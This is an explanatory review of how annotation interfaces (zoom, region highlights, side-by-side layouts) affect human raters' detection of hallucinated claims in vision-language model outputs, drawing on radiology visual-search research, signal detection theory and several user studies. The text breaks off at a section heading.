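# Annotation interfaces for checking visual grounding: zoom, highlighting and side-by-side views

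## How people check a claim against an image, and how detection is measured

Vision-language models are AI systems that take in an image, a chart or a video and write text about it, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a reading of a graph. Some of this text does not match the image, a mismatch researchers usually call a hallucination. To find out how often and where hallucinations occur, developers pay people, known as raters or annotators, to compare the text with the image. The annotation interface is the screen they use to do this. The simplest version shows the image, the text and a place to record a verdict. It can also include a zoom control, boxes or arrows on the image, a layout that keeps the image next to the statement being checked, or a timeline for stepping through video. Each addition takes effort to build and may slow the rater down, so it is worth including only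 if it helps people catch errors they would otherwise miss.

There is little direct evidence on how people check a claim against an image. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking AI output said they check it at least some of the time, but Kelley and colleagues found little earlier research on how people do so. The best measurements of how people miss things in pictures come from radiology and from laboratory studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors.

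A claim is one statement in a model's output that a person can judge true or false on its own. A grounding error is a claim that the image, chart or video does not support.

### One image, ten claims

In an invented example, a model makes ten claims about a photograph of a fruit stall in a street market: a woman stands behind the stall; she wears a green apron; oranges fill the front crate; lemons lie to the left of the oranges; a handwritten sign prices the oranges at £2 a bowl; four paper bags hang from a hook; a man in a cap is paying; a dog lies under the table; a striped awning covers the stall; the street is busy. Eight of these are right. The price on the sign is £3, and there is no dog.

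To check the price on the sign, the rater reads the claim, finds the sign, reads the figure on it, decides whether it matches the claim, and records a verdict. Any of these five steps can go wrong. She may skim past the price in the claim. She may never look at the sign because £2 sounds about right. If the sign is only twenty pixels high on her screen, she may mistake a 3 for a 2. She may read the 3 correctly but accept the claim anyway because she thinks the sign belongs to the lemons. Or she may decide correctly and click on the wrong line.

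Checking the claim about the dog is different because there is no dog in the picture. She has to search the whole space under the table, and perhaps the rest of the picture, before she can call the claim wrong. She might mistake a dark bag in the shadow for the dog and stop searching too soon.

Developers use verdicts like hers to train reward models, which score a model's outputs so that training can favour the better ones, and to train and test automatic hallucination detectors. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) adds that a good detector can also filter faulty captions out of the data used to train the next model. If the rater misses the dog, a reward model is trained to accept it, and a detector tested against the same label is marked wrong for correctly flagging it.

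### Types of grounding error, and whether there is a place to look

In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues sort the errors in VisionHall, their dataset of model-written image descriptions with human labels, into six types: object, attribute, number, text in the scene, relation, and fact (a mistake about a named person, place or other entity). Saito and colleagues divide spatial mistakes more finely, into relation, location and direction, and keep a separate category, "Illusion", for things that are not in the image. Separating these absent things from spatial mistakes matters a great deal for interface design, since a zoom or a box needs a place to act on.

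| Error | At the fruit stall | Where the rater must look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A melon described as a pumpkin | One region |
| Wrong attribute | A green apron described as blue | One region |
| Wrong reading | £3 described as £2 | One region, often tiny |
| Wrong direction | The woman faces left, not right | One region |
| Wrong position or relation | Lemons on the wrong side of the oranges | Two regions together |
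| Wrong count | Five bags described as four | Every instance, perhaps scattered |
| Wrong time (video) | The man pays before he chooses, not after | Two moments |
| Absent object | The dog | Everywhere it could be |
| Whole-scene claim | A quiet street described as busy | The whole image |
| Omission | The description leaves out a second customer | No claim to start from |

Among the human-labelled errors in VisionHall, 42% concern objects, 31% attributes, 11% numbers, 9% relations, 5% facts and 3% scene text. These figures do not show how many errors can be traced to a specific place in the image, because the object category includes both misnamed objects and absent ones. Factual errors can also be hard to locate. One description put an Italian railway station in Germany, and an annotator could not correct this by zooming in unless a sign in the picture identified the country.

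When a model mentions an object that is not in the image, it also tends to make further false claims about that object. Wada and colleagues point out that a model that mentions absent apples may go on to describe where they sit in relation to other things. None of these claims has its own region in the image.

The usual measures don't count omissions. VisionHall's raters click on wrong words in the text, so their clicks can't mark what a description leaves out. An interface could help raters catch a larger share of wrong claims without helping them find omissions.

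### Search, recognition and decision errors

When a rater accepts a false claim, the label does not show which step failed. Missed tumours pose the same problem in radiology, so Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues recorded the eye movements of clinicians looking for lung nodules in chest X-rays. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of this line of work, describes the three types of error that emerged from it. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it long enough to take it in but does not report it.

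Kundel and Nodine counted a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule as looking at it, and used a viewing time of 600 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors. By these criteria, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

Those shares can't be assumed to hold for other tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* collects cases where the mix is quite different. Decision errors made up a fairly small share in lung screening with CT scans, and search errors almost disappeared when readers watched a virtual fly-through of the colon. For mammography, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that readers never searched the relevant area for 24–36% of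 missed targets. The 600-millisecond cut-off will also misclassify some errors because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

Claim checking differs greatly from all of these because the rater has a sentence that names the thing to look for and often its position, while a radiologist does not know what, if anything, is there. For a claim with an obvious region, true search errors should be rarer than in X-ray reading, and most of those that remain are probably cases where the claim sounded plausible and the rater never checked. A failed search can also lead a rater to mark a correct claim as wrong, as would happen if the dog were there, deep in shadow, and she did not find it.

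The division is useful mainly because each kind of failure calls for a different remedy. Marking where the evidence for a claim is in the image could prevent search errors, as could a timestamp or a good timeline control in video. Magnification helps with recognition errors, since it turns the blur on the sign into a 3. Decision errors are harder to prevent. Keeping the image beside the claim might help, because the rater can then compare the two without having to remember either. A clear written rule about, say, when dark blue counts as black might also help. None of these features can do much about the dog, though a response form that requires a verdict on each claim at least makes the rater stop at it.

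In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) tested one such remedy in the laboratory. Students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 24 letters scattered over a noisy grey background. On some trials yellow squares surrounded every letter, showing where the letters were but not which one was the T. The squares reduced misses, but reliably only for the faintest targets. Eye tracking showed that without squares, people who missed a faint T had mostly never looked near it. With squares they did look near it, and most of the remaining misses of faint targets were recognition errors, meaning that people looked at the T without recognizing it. In an annotation interface, magnification would be the way to address these remaining errors.

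In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the yellow squares made no significant difference to speed. In the second, they slowed people down on the more visible targets, where they had brought no benefit, and an earlier online version also found slower searches. Searching for letters on noise is very different from checking a claim against an image of market stalls. A mark tied to one claim also carries far more information than a square around every item, so it should help more when it is right but, unlike the yellow squares, can do harm when it is wrong.

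Radiology readers who have found one abnormality are more likely to miss a second, and people checking ten claims against one picture may face a similar risk. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* discusses a study in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, and recognition errors were 20% more common in searches with several targets than in searches with one. It is an open question whether a rater who catches the wrong price becomes less careful about checking the dog. Requiring a separate verdict for each claim may reduce the effect, because the rater then has no reason to stop after finding the first error.

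### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

An interface that made raters mark everything as wrong would catch every error. Any fair measure therefore has to take account of the correct claims as well. The hit rate is the share of wrong claims that the rater marks as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that she marks as wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, combines the two into a pair of numbers:

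d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the rater separates wrong claims from correct ones; at zero she is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she marks a claim as wrong. At c = 0 she leans neither way, and when c is positive she leans towards accepting claims.

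Suppose she checks 100 descriptions like the one of the fruit stall, with 1,000 claims in total, 200 of them wrong. She marks 140 of the wrong claims and 40 of the 800 correct ones. Her hit rate is 70% and her false alarm rate is 5%, so d′ = 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17, and c = −½(0.52 − 1.64), or 0.56.

Suppose a new interface raises her hits from 140 to 160. If her false alarms stay at 40, d′ rises to 2.49, which means she has become better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. But if her false alarms rise to 74, d′ is still 2.17 and only c changes, from 0.56 to 0.24. She has become more willing to object, and stricter instructions might have had the same effect without a new interface. The two cases look the same in a trial that reports only the errors caught.

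The formulas assume that the evidence for wrong claims and the evidence for correct claims follow bell curves of the same width, which may not be true. Also, z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, so a single description with two errors yields no usable d′. Researchers need many wrong claims per rater, and these are becoming harder to find.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Prevalence is the share of claims in the workload that are wrong. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. People missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1% (recounted in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

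Two changes in behaviour seem to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, and eye tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target. They also require more evidence before they say yes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hits and false alarms typically both fall when targets are rare, which is what a stricter criterion for saying yes would produce.

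Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are hasty key presses, which people will correct if given the chance. This is a good reason to include an undo button, but hasty key presses don't explain the whole effect. As Kunar replies, later experiments removed these errors and people still missed more of the rare targets.

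Radiologists, like students in laboratory studies, miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases were positive. According to a summary on the site HealthManagement, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the clinic's readers missed 30% of the cancers, while the readers in the high-prevalence session missed 12%.

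Caption checking now falls in the difficult part of this range, because strong models make few errors. Saito and colleagues found errors in 26.6% of the sentences written by ShareGPT, an open captioning model from 2023, but in only 6.5% of those by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sentences in their data are about 17 words long and may contain several claims, so the error rate per claim is even lower. The rarer errors are also subtler. Automatic detectors had more trouble with mistakes by strong models than by weak ones, and people probably do too.

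The laboratory percentages will not apply directly to checking claims against images. A claim tells the rater what to look at, so "stopping early" here would mean not looking at all because the rater assumes the model is right as usual. The shift in criterion does not depend on search, so it very probably does carry over.

When errors are rare, a rater's error marks are also less reliable, even if her behaviour does not change. With a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, she would mark 186 real errors and 37 correct sentences among 1,000 ShareGPT sentences, so about five in six of her marks would be right. Among 1,000 GPT-5 sentences, she would mark 46 real errors and 47 correct sentences, so about half of her marks would be wrong.

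*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with a related method, in which people search some trials with known targets and are told afterwards how they did. The benefit seems to come from a belief that targets are more common, and it applies to targets that resemble the planted ones. An annotation team that planted false claims about colour in its workload might therefore make its raters better at catching colour errors but not counting errors.

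Another option is to use two readers. In earlier work that Kunar describes, pairs of observers missed fewer rare cancers in mammograms than single observers did. The benefit came from higher sensitivity (d′) when pairs looked at the image together, and from a smaller shift in response bias (c) when they worked separately.

### How current datasets collect their labels

For VisionHall, Wada and colleagues had 211 people label 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, about 32 per person, in Label Studio, an open-source annotation tool. They recruited people of any background through a public crowdsourcing platform and discarded responses that looked suspicious. The supplementary material of *ZINA* includes the full instructions, which are short. Raters see an image and a caption, click on any word that the image contradicts, and pick one of the six error types, ignoring bad grammar. For example,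 if a sign reads GO and the caption has "STOP", they click on "STOP".

The descriptions average 174 words, and the instructions ask raters only to click on words that are wrong. This makes marking quick, but every word without a click counts as correct, so the labels don't distinguish words the rater checked and accepted from words the rater never got to. Wada and colleagues describe the procedure without giving a figure for agreement between raters.

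In HalDec-Bench, raters label each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. Saito and colleagues chose to label whole sentences because raters disagree more about exactly which words are wrong. Raters record the type of error on a second screen. The "unknown" label covers smells and wind, which no image shows, but also objects too small to recognise, and the benchmark excludes these sentences from scoring. With a better zoom, raters might have been able to label some of them correct or incorrect.

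The researchers put more effort into selecting and checking annotators than into the interface. Five annotators did a pilot of 100 images, and only those who met the standard continued. Each of them then checked 1,000 to 2,000 images. At the dataset's average of 6.7 sentences per image, that is about 6,700 to 13,400 verdicts, enough for fatigue to matter. The researchers inspected every batch of about 200 images and sent poor ones back. They then combined the annotators' votes, giving trusted annotators more weight, and reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had called incorrect.

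In a final check of 539 sentences reported by Saito and colleagues, 97% of the labels were judged right, which leaves about 16 wrong. The hit rate for incorrect sentences could be lower than 97%, because only about 16% of the sentences in the whole benchmark count as incorrect, or roughly 87 in a sample of that size. If all 16 wrong labels were missed errors, the hit rate would be about 84%. The paper does not split the wrong labels into misses and false alarms, so the true rate may well be higher.

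The oldest of the three datasets, MHaluBench, dates from 2024, and its captions come from models that have since been superseded. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to split each response into claims. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled the claims, and a majority vote settled doubtful cases. A response counted as hallucinatory if any claim in it did. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.822 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because all three annotators could miss the same error.

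The voting rule strongly affects the hit rate. If three raters like the one above each have a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote still misses 22% of the errors, although false alarms fall below 1%. If one objection is enough, misses drop to 3% and false alarms rise to 14%. HalDec-Bench uses a rule close to the second one and relies on the researchers' review to remove false alarms. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence, because Li and colleagues found that some misses in hard displays were deterministic, with the same person missing the same target again on a second look. If a detail is too small for anyone to make out, more votes will not help, but magnification might.

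None of the three projects reports testing its interface against another. Comparing their results cannot replace such a test, because the datasets differ in their images, models, raters and what counts as a single error.

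## Linking each claim to a highlighted region of the image

A region link connects a claim to the part of the image said to support it, so that the rater doesn't have to search for it. The link usually appears on screen as a highlight, such as a box, an outline, a point or an arrow. For example, if the rater clicks on the claim that a handwritten sign prices the oranges at £2 a bowl, a box appears around the sign and she only has to read it. The best evidence on whether such links help comes from two experiments on answers that AI systems had drawn from web pages, because both compared people working with and without links. Other studies showed everyone the links, or only asked people how useful they found them.

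### How an interface makes a link

The software first has to split the output into claims. "A woman in a green apron stands behind the stall" contains two, one about what she is wearing and one about where she is standing. Some sentences can't be checked on their own after splitting. If the next sentence is "They cost £2 a bowl", "they" has to be replaced with "the oranges" first. For answers about charts, Goswami, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartCitor*, had a language model rewrite each answer as independent sentences that together keep the original meaning. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, avoided the problem by training a model to write chest X-ray reports with at most one finding per sentence.

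The next step is to propose a region for each claim, which the model can do itself by writing coordinates. MAIRA-2 divides the X-ray into a grid of 100 by 100 positions and writes the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box after a sentence. A grid like this is coarse for small details. On a screen 1,000 pixels tall, the twenty-pixel price sign would be two rows high, so a box that was off by two rows would miss it.

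Another method is to let the model choose from a numbered list. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a browser extension of the same name that numbers every visible element of a web page and records its position on the screen. When the model answers a user's question, it cites the number of the element that supports each claim and quotes the exact words. For example, when asked what time a recreation centre closes on Friday, it cites element 45, a line in the timetable. If the evidence has no element of its own, such as a car park on a map, the system takes a screenshot and marks the place with boxes and arrows. For a photograph, which has no ready-made list of elements, an object detector can produce one.

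A model can also find the region before it answers. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExVQA, a model that does this for questions about scanned documents. It marks the parts of the page that bear on the question, predicts a box around the answer, crops the page to that box and reads the answer from the crop alone. The box therefore shows where the answer came from. However, CoExVQA is less accurate than the model it was built on when that model can see the whole page. On DocVQA, a standard test for questions about documents, CoExVQA scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for the original model. On a larger dataset the gap was narrower, 0.78 against 0.92.

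A rater is judging whether a claim is true, so the most useful box marks the evidence that settles the question, whether or not the model relied on it. When the claim is wrong, the box has to mark the evidence against it. A box around the sign shows that £2 is a mistake. If the software boxes only supporting evidence, such as the bowl of oranges, the rater won't see the mistake.

A highlight should leave the detail visible. Indrehus and colleagues showed 17 people two ways of marking an answer: a plain rectangle and a dark overlay that hid everything else on the page. Eleven preferred the rectangle and five the overlay, and those who chose the rectangle mentioned that it hid less and showed the exact words. A highlight should also contrast with its background. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) used red highlights, which one participant found hardly stood out on a Reddit page that was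 already mostly red. Almost any single colour will blend into some part of a photograph of a fruit stall, so an outline with a light and a dark edge is probably safer.

Finally, interfaces differ in when they show the highlight. In PageGuide, the user clicks a numbered reference in the answer, and the page scrolls to the evidence and draws an animated mark around it. HANSEL, a tool for checking what web agents have done, shows its highlights as soon as a page opens. Permanent highlights suit a long page with a few pieces of evidence. With ten claims about one photograph, they would cover the picture in overlapping boxes, and the rater would have to work out which box belonged to which claim. Highlighting on click shows the evidence for one claim at a time. The timing also affects how much harm a wrong highlight can do.

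### Claims that one box cannot settle

A single box is enough for a claim about the price on the sign or the colour of the apron. The claim that the lemons lie to the left of the oranges needs two boxes, preferably in different colours and each with a label. Similarly, when a user looking at a map asks PageGuide for parking near a certain hall, it boxes the hall and the car park and draws the relation between them.

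Counts are harder to link to a region. Suppose five paper bags hang from a hook and the model has written "four". If it draws a box around each bag it counted, all four boxes will contain real bags. A rater who confirms each box will accept the claim, because the missed bag has no box. A better link would number the bags and put a larger frame around the whole cluster, so that the rater looks for anything left over. Overcounts should be easier to catch, since the extra box must surround either something that isn't a bag or a bag that already has a box.

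A claim that something is absent has no object to highlight, so to check that no customer is carrying an umbrella, the rater has to look at every customer. In their rules for X-ray reports, Bannur and colleagues give no box to "No pneumothorax" (no air has leaked into the space around the lung) or "Lungs are clear", or to abnormal findings with no specific location, such as "Diffuse opacity". This is reasonable for a report, but it leaves the reader without help on the sentences that take the most searching to check. An interface could instead mark the area to search, such as both lungs or each customer's hands.

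The dog under the table poses the opposite problem. The claim names an object, so software that must supply a box for every claim will put one somewhere, perhaps around the dark bag in the shadow. The rater may see at once that it is a bag, or she may take it for a dog because both the text and the box suggest one.

If the software is allowed to leave out the box, a missing box can serve as a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. The agent wrote in its working that it was answering from its own knowledge, so HANSEL would have no page to display as evidence, and the empty list would alert the user. But this only works if the interface distinguishes claims that something is present from claims that it is absent, because a sentence without a box in a MAIRA-2 report may simply describe something normal.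 If the model gives no region for a claim that something is in the image, the interface could state this explicitly, so that the rater doesn't assume the claim needs no checking.

A highlighted box doesn't help annotators check claims about the whole scene, such as whether the street is busy, and linking claims to regions can't help them find details the text omits.

### The PageGuide experiment

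Nguyen and colleagues asked 92 students to judge whether an AI agent had answered a question or completed a task correctly. Each student did eight tasks, some with PageGuide's links and some without. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In "Find" tasks, the students checked an answer against a single web page, and in "Guide" tasks, they checked an agent's browsing steps. The evidence was text in some tasks and visual in others.

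| Answers judged | Right verdicts without links | Right verdicts with links |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 65% | 77% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 70% |
| Correct answers | 71% | 86% |
| Answers with visual evidence | 63% | 74% |

The results are given separately for wrong and correct answers, so they show how students improved. The hit rate rose from 60% to 70%, while the false alarm rate fell from 29% to 14%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6, and the criterion moved slightly towards accepting answers, from 0.15 to 0.28. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but it is clear that the links helped students tell wrong answers from correct ones, and that students did not catch more errors by being more suspicious.

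In absolute terms, the links changed students' judgments of correct answers more than their judgments of wrong ones. GPT-5's captions had errors in 6.5% of sentences, so a batch of 1,000 sentences would contain 65 wrong ones. If the students' rates applied to that batch, links would raise the number of errors caught from 39 to about 46 and cut false alarms from about 270 to 130. An annotation team that reviews every flagged sentence would notice the drop in false alarms first. In practice, the rates would not hold when so few sentences are wrong. Half of the answers the students checked were wrong, and even then they accepted 30% of the wrong ones with the links.

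With the links, the students' average time per task fell from 73 to 67 seconds. A statistical model of the times estimated the reduction at 5.6 seconds. The modelled figure is more reliable, because the times reported for subgroups of tasks do not average to the overall times. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the links reduced manual searching.

An earlier version of their paper suggests how large that reduction can be, though from a different experiment, in which 94 students did tasks with either PageGuide or ordinary browser tools. With PageGuide, they scrolled about 5 times per task instead of about 13, and selected text 0.08 times instead of 0.18. These averages include tasks in which students hid unwanted parts of a page, and the students without PageGuide had no AI answer to check. The figures therefore show how much the links can replace looking around the page, but provide little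 evidence about error detection. Accuracy in the Find tasks was 86% with PageGuide and 81% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some participants in the 92-student experiment said they could not see the page when they worked without links. If this was true in general, the experiment was a poor test of highlighting, because it compared having evidence with having none. The description of the set-up rules this out for the Find tasks, where students in both conditions had the web page and those with PageGuide also had the numbered references and highlights. For the Guide tasks, the paper is inconsistent. According to an appendix, students in both conditions reviewed screenshots taken before and after each of the agent's steps, but according to the questionnaire's caption, the version without links omitted them. If the caption is right, part of the gain came from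 being able to see what the agent had seen. The 12-point overall gain combines both kinds of task, so it may overstate the effect of highlighting alone.

PageGuide's own evidence was far from perfect. Nguyen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect and the score falls when the system marks irrelevant things or misses relevant ones. Students improved despite these errors, so more accurate links might help more. But a link to roughly the right place may already provide most of the benefit, since someone who lands in the right part of a timetable can find the exact line without help.

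Links from claims to image regions are likely to help less when checking a caption against a photograph like the fruit stall than they did in PageGuide's Find tasks. The pages in those tasks were long, with a median of about 10,000 words and 26 images, so a link that jumped to the right place saved a lot of searching. The whole fruit stall fits on one screen, and most raters will find the apron without a box. The benefit there is likely to come mainly from making sure that the rater looks at all. Checking a street map, a crowded chart or a scanned form is much more like PageGuide's tasks. The gain on visual evidence was an encouraging 11 points, almost the same as the gain overall. However, the students gave one verdict on a whole answer, while a list of claims already directs a rater's attention to each claim in turn.

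### HANSEL and the checking of web agents

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL in a smaller experiment with a similar aim. An agent searching for a flat may visit half a dozen pages and apply several filters before it answers. HANSEL picks out the pages the answer depends on, reopens them with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, using HANSEL for half and an ordinary chat interface with links to the agent's sources for the other half. They could also consult a log of the agent's steps in both conditions. When the agent's answer was wrong, they had to find and submit the right one.

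Participants submitted the right answer in 75.0% of cases with the ordinary interface and 82.1% with HANSEL, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .29). Each condition included 28 wrong answers, of which participants corrected 17 (60.7%) with the ordinary interface and 19 (67.9%) with HANSEL. The gain is similar in direction and rough size to that in the PageGuide experiment, but two extra corrections could easily be chance.

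The saving in time was much clearer. Among the cases that ended with the right answer, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds. People who used the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, while those with HANSEL could usually start from the evidence. Ten participants said the highlights directed their attention. But HANSEL also chose the right pages and restored their filters, which must have saved time too.

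Participants' impressions improved far more than their accuracy. Their confidence in their answers rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and they rated HANSEL's help in spotting problems at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary interface. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were right. An annotation team that chose its interface by asking raters which one helped them find errors could therefore pick one that mostly made them more confident.

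### Detection and helpfulness in other studies

CoExVQA's user evaluation measured how well people could detect wrong answers. Indrehus and colleagues showed 17 people, most of them students, six questions about scanned documents. Each question came with the model's answer, a box around the region the answer was read from and a coloured map of the parts of the page the model marked as relevant. Four of the answers were correct and two were wrong. Over the 102 judgements, participants accepted 88% of the correct answers and rejected 91% of the wrong ones.

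These rates are excellent, and far better than those of the students using PageGuide, but we can't credit the boxes for them. Every participant saw the boxes on every item, so we can't know how many errors they would have caught without the boxes. The wrong answers they judged were also all about the same two documents, which may have been easy.

The boxes probably did give the errors away to some extent. Participants rated their quality at 6.2 out of 7 when the answer was correct and 2.9 when it was wrong. Across the whole test set, the box covered on average 70% of the area of the true answer when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. Since CoExVQA can read only what is inside the box, a mistake about where to look shows up as a box in an odd place, but a reading mistake does not. In one example the model boxed the correct figure for a year's spending on publications, 10,596, and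 read it as 10,646. That box is useful in the same way as the one around the £3 sign, because it brings the rater to the number, though she has to read it for herself.

In another part of the evaluation, participants tried to answer the question from the marks on the page, without seeing the model's answer. They succeeded 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. They were also much less confident in the second case, and Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the marks do not lead people into false confidence. The low success rate may also mean that a misplaced box keeps people from finding the right answer, even with the document in front of them. But participants were told to rely only on the marks, so the result doesn't show that a wrong box would stop a rater who was free to search the page.

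In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attach a point in the image to each step of its reasoning. They then recruited 20 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to rate 80 of these steps. Each person saw a photograph with a blue circle 100 pixels wide and a sentence that referred to it, then said whether the circle overlapped the thing described and how much it helped them understand the sentence.

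The raters judged that 73% of the circles were in the right place. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated those circles 3.81 for helpfulness on average, and the others 2.26. This suggests that people notice and dislike misplaced circles, although the same people answered both questions about the same picture, and someone who has just decided that a circle is in the wrong place is unlikely to call it helpful. The raters also didn't have to decide whether the sentence was true, so a circle could score 5 for showing clearly which bag the sentence was about, even if the rater overlooked that the sentence had the colour wrong.

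The study is more useful for its estimate of how often pointers miss the right region. More than a quarter missed, even though the images were ordinary photographs and the researchers had kept only sentences that made sense on their own. The model was small and dates from 2025, so current systems may well do better, but a team that adds region links to its interface should measure the miss rate on its own images before giving the links to raters.

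### Finding the bar behind a number

Links are especially useful for charts, where a claim often depends on one bar among dozens, but they are also harder to make there. For example, the 12 million in "Sales rose by 12 million between 2019 and 2021" may not be printed anywhere on the chart, because it comes from subtracting one bar's value from another's.

Goswami and colleagues do this by first converting the chart into a table. A vision-language model writes out the chart's values as a table, redraws the chart from that table and corrects any differences from the original. A language model then splits the answer into separate statements and writes short descriptions of the rows, columns and cells, so that each number appears with its label and unit. It scores each row and column for relevance, discards those below a threshold, and ranks the remaining cells by how directly they support the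 statement. Finally, an object detector finds all the bars, line segments and pie slices in the image, and the vision-language model matches the chosen cells to them. For the claim about sales, this should produce one box around the 2019 bar and another around the 2021 bar.

Having the data behind a chart and the position of every bar on file removes most of this guesswork. Software can compare the words of the question with the axis labels, and if only one bar fits, that bar is the evidence. For a calculation, it can follow a short program that works out the answer and mark each value the program uses. Some simple claims need evidence from many bars. To confirm that sales were lowest in 2014, a program has to compare all the years, so a box around the 2014 bar is not enough, because the rater also needs to see that no other bar is shorter.

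A claim can be false even when its boxes mark the correct bars, because the model may subtract the values incorrectly. If the interface printed each bar's value beside its box, the rater could at least check the subtraction without reading the axis again.

ChartCitor's boxes were only modestly accurate. Goswami and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions as a percentage of the total area the two cover. ChartCitor scored 27.4%, compared with 18.6% for a simpler system that also started from a list of detected elements, and 12.5% and 13.8% for two general-purpose models that wrote the coordinates directly. All of them had trouble with pie charts, where a rectangle fits a slice badly. The models are now several generations old, so these scores are probably well below what is possible today, but it is worth testing whether newer models also do better when they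 choose from a list than when they write coordinates.

Five people then rated ChartCitor's citations on 250 questions. They called 41% completely accurate and 17% completely inaccurate. When GPT-4o supplied the citations directly, the figures were 28% and 31%. Goswami and colleagues also write that the system helps professionals save time on fact-checking, based on one participant's estimate that checking trends in ten documents would take 20 minutes instead of five hours. The study did not measure how quickly people checked claims or how many errors they caught.

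### Boxes in radiology reports

MAIRA-2 comes closest to giving every claim in a description its own link to the image. A sentence can have several boxes if its finding needs them. A radiologist who reads that there is a shadow in the lower left lung can look straight at the area the model has boxed.

Bannur and colleagues used a language model to check whether each generated sentence followed from a radiologist's report, and they counted its boxes as correct if at least half of their area fell within the boxes for the matching findings. On their two test sets, 69% and 80% of the correct sentences with boxes had them in the right place. When they included incorrect sentences with boxes, the shares fell to 34% and 37%.

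Dividing the second pair of figures by the first implies that only about half of the sentences with boxes agreed with the radiologist's report. Some of the others may describe real findings that the radiologist left out. Even so, the model draws boxes for false findings as readily as for true ones. On one test set, more than 70% of all sentences were correct, so the sentences with boxes were less reliable than the rest, probably because calling something normal is a safer guess. A reader who took a box as a sign of a real finding would be wrong about half the time.

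The boxes may still help with checking. A box around a patch of healthy lung may show a radiologist that a finding is false, just as a box around the dark bag might show that the supposed dog is a bag. Bannur and colleagues present this benefit as a hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers could give radiologists the same faulty reports with and without boxes and count the false sentences they miss.

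## When highlights are wrong or incomplete, and when to show them

Region links help when they point to the right place, but they often point to the wrong one. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept what a system says or marks even though it is wrong. A team can try to reduce overreliance by changing when the highlight appears or what it marks. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medical images, letter search and written answers, with very little from claims about photographs.

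### A wrong box and an incomplete box

Suppose the lemons at the fruit stall have their own sign, which reads £2, and the model claims that the oranges cost £2 a bowl. The software looks for support for the claim and draws a box around the lemons' sign. The rater reads £2 in the box and accepts the claim. She read the price correctly, but she relied on the box and assumed that the sign was for the oranges.

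An accurate box can also cause a rater to miss an error. Suppose the model claims that the man in the cap is the only customer, and the software draws a box around him. The rater sees him holding out money and accepts the claim. She never looks at the edge of the picture, where a second customer stands half hidden by the awning, because she has already found the man the claim describes.

Accepting the wrong sign for the price is a decision error and overlooking the second customer is a search error, in the terms Kundel and Nodine used for X-rays. A reminder to check what each sign belongs to might prevent the decision error. The search error is harder to prevent because the box gives the rater a reason to stop looking before she reaches the evidence.

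### Reliable marks and early quitting

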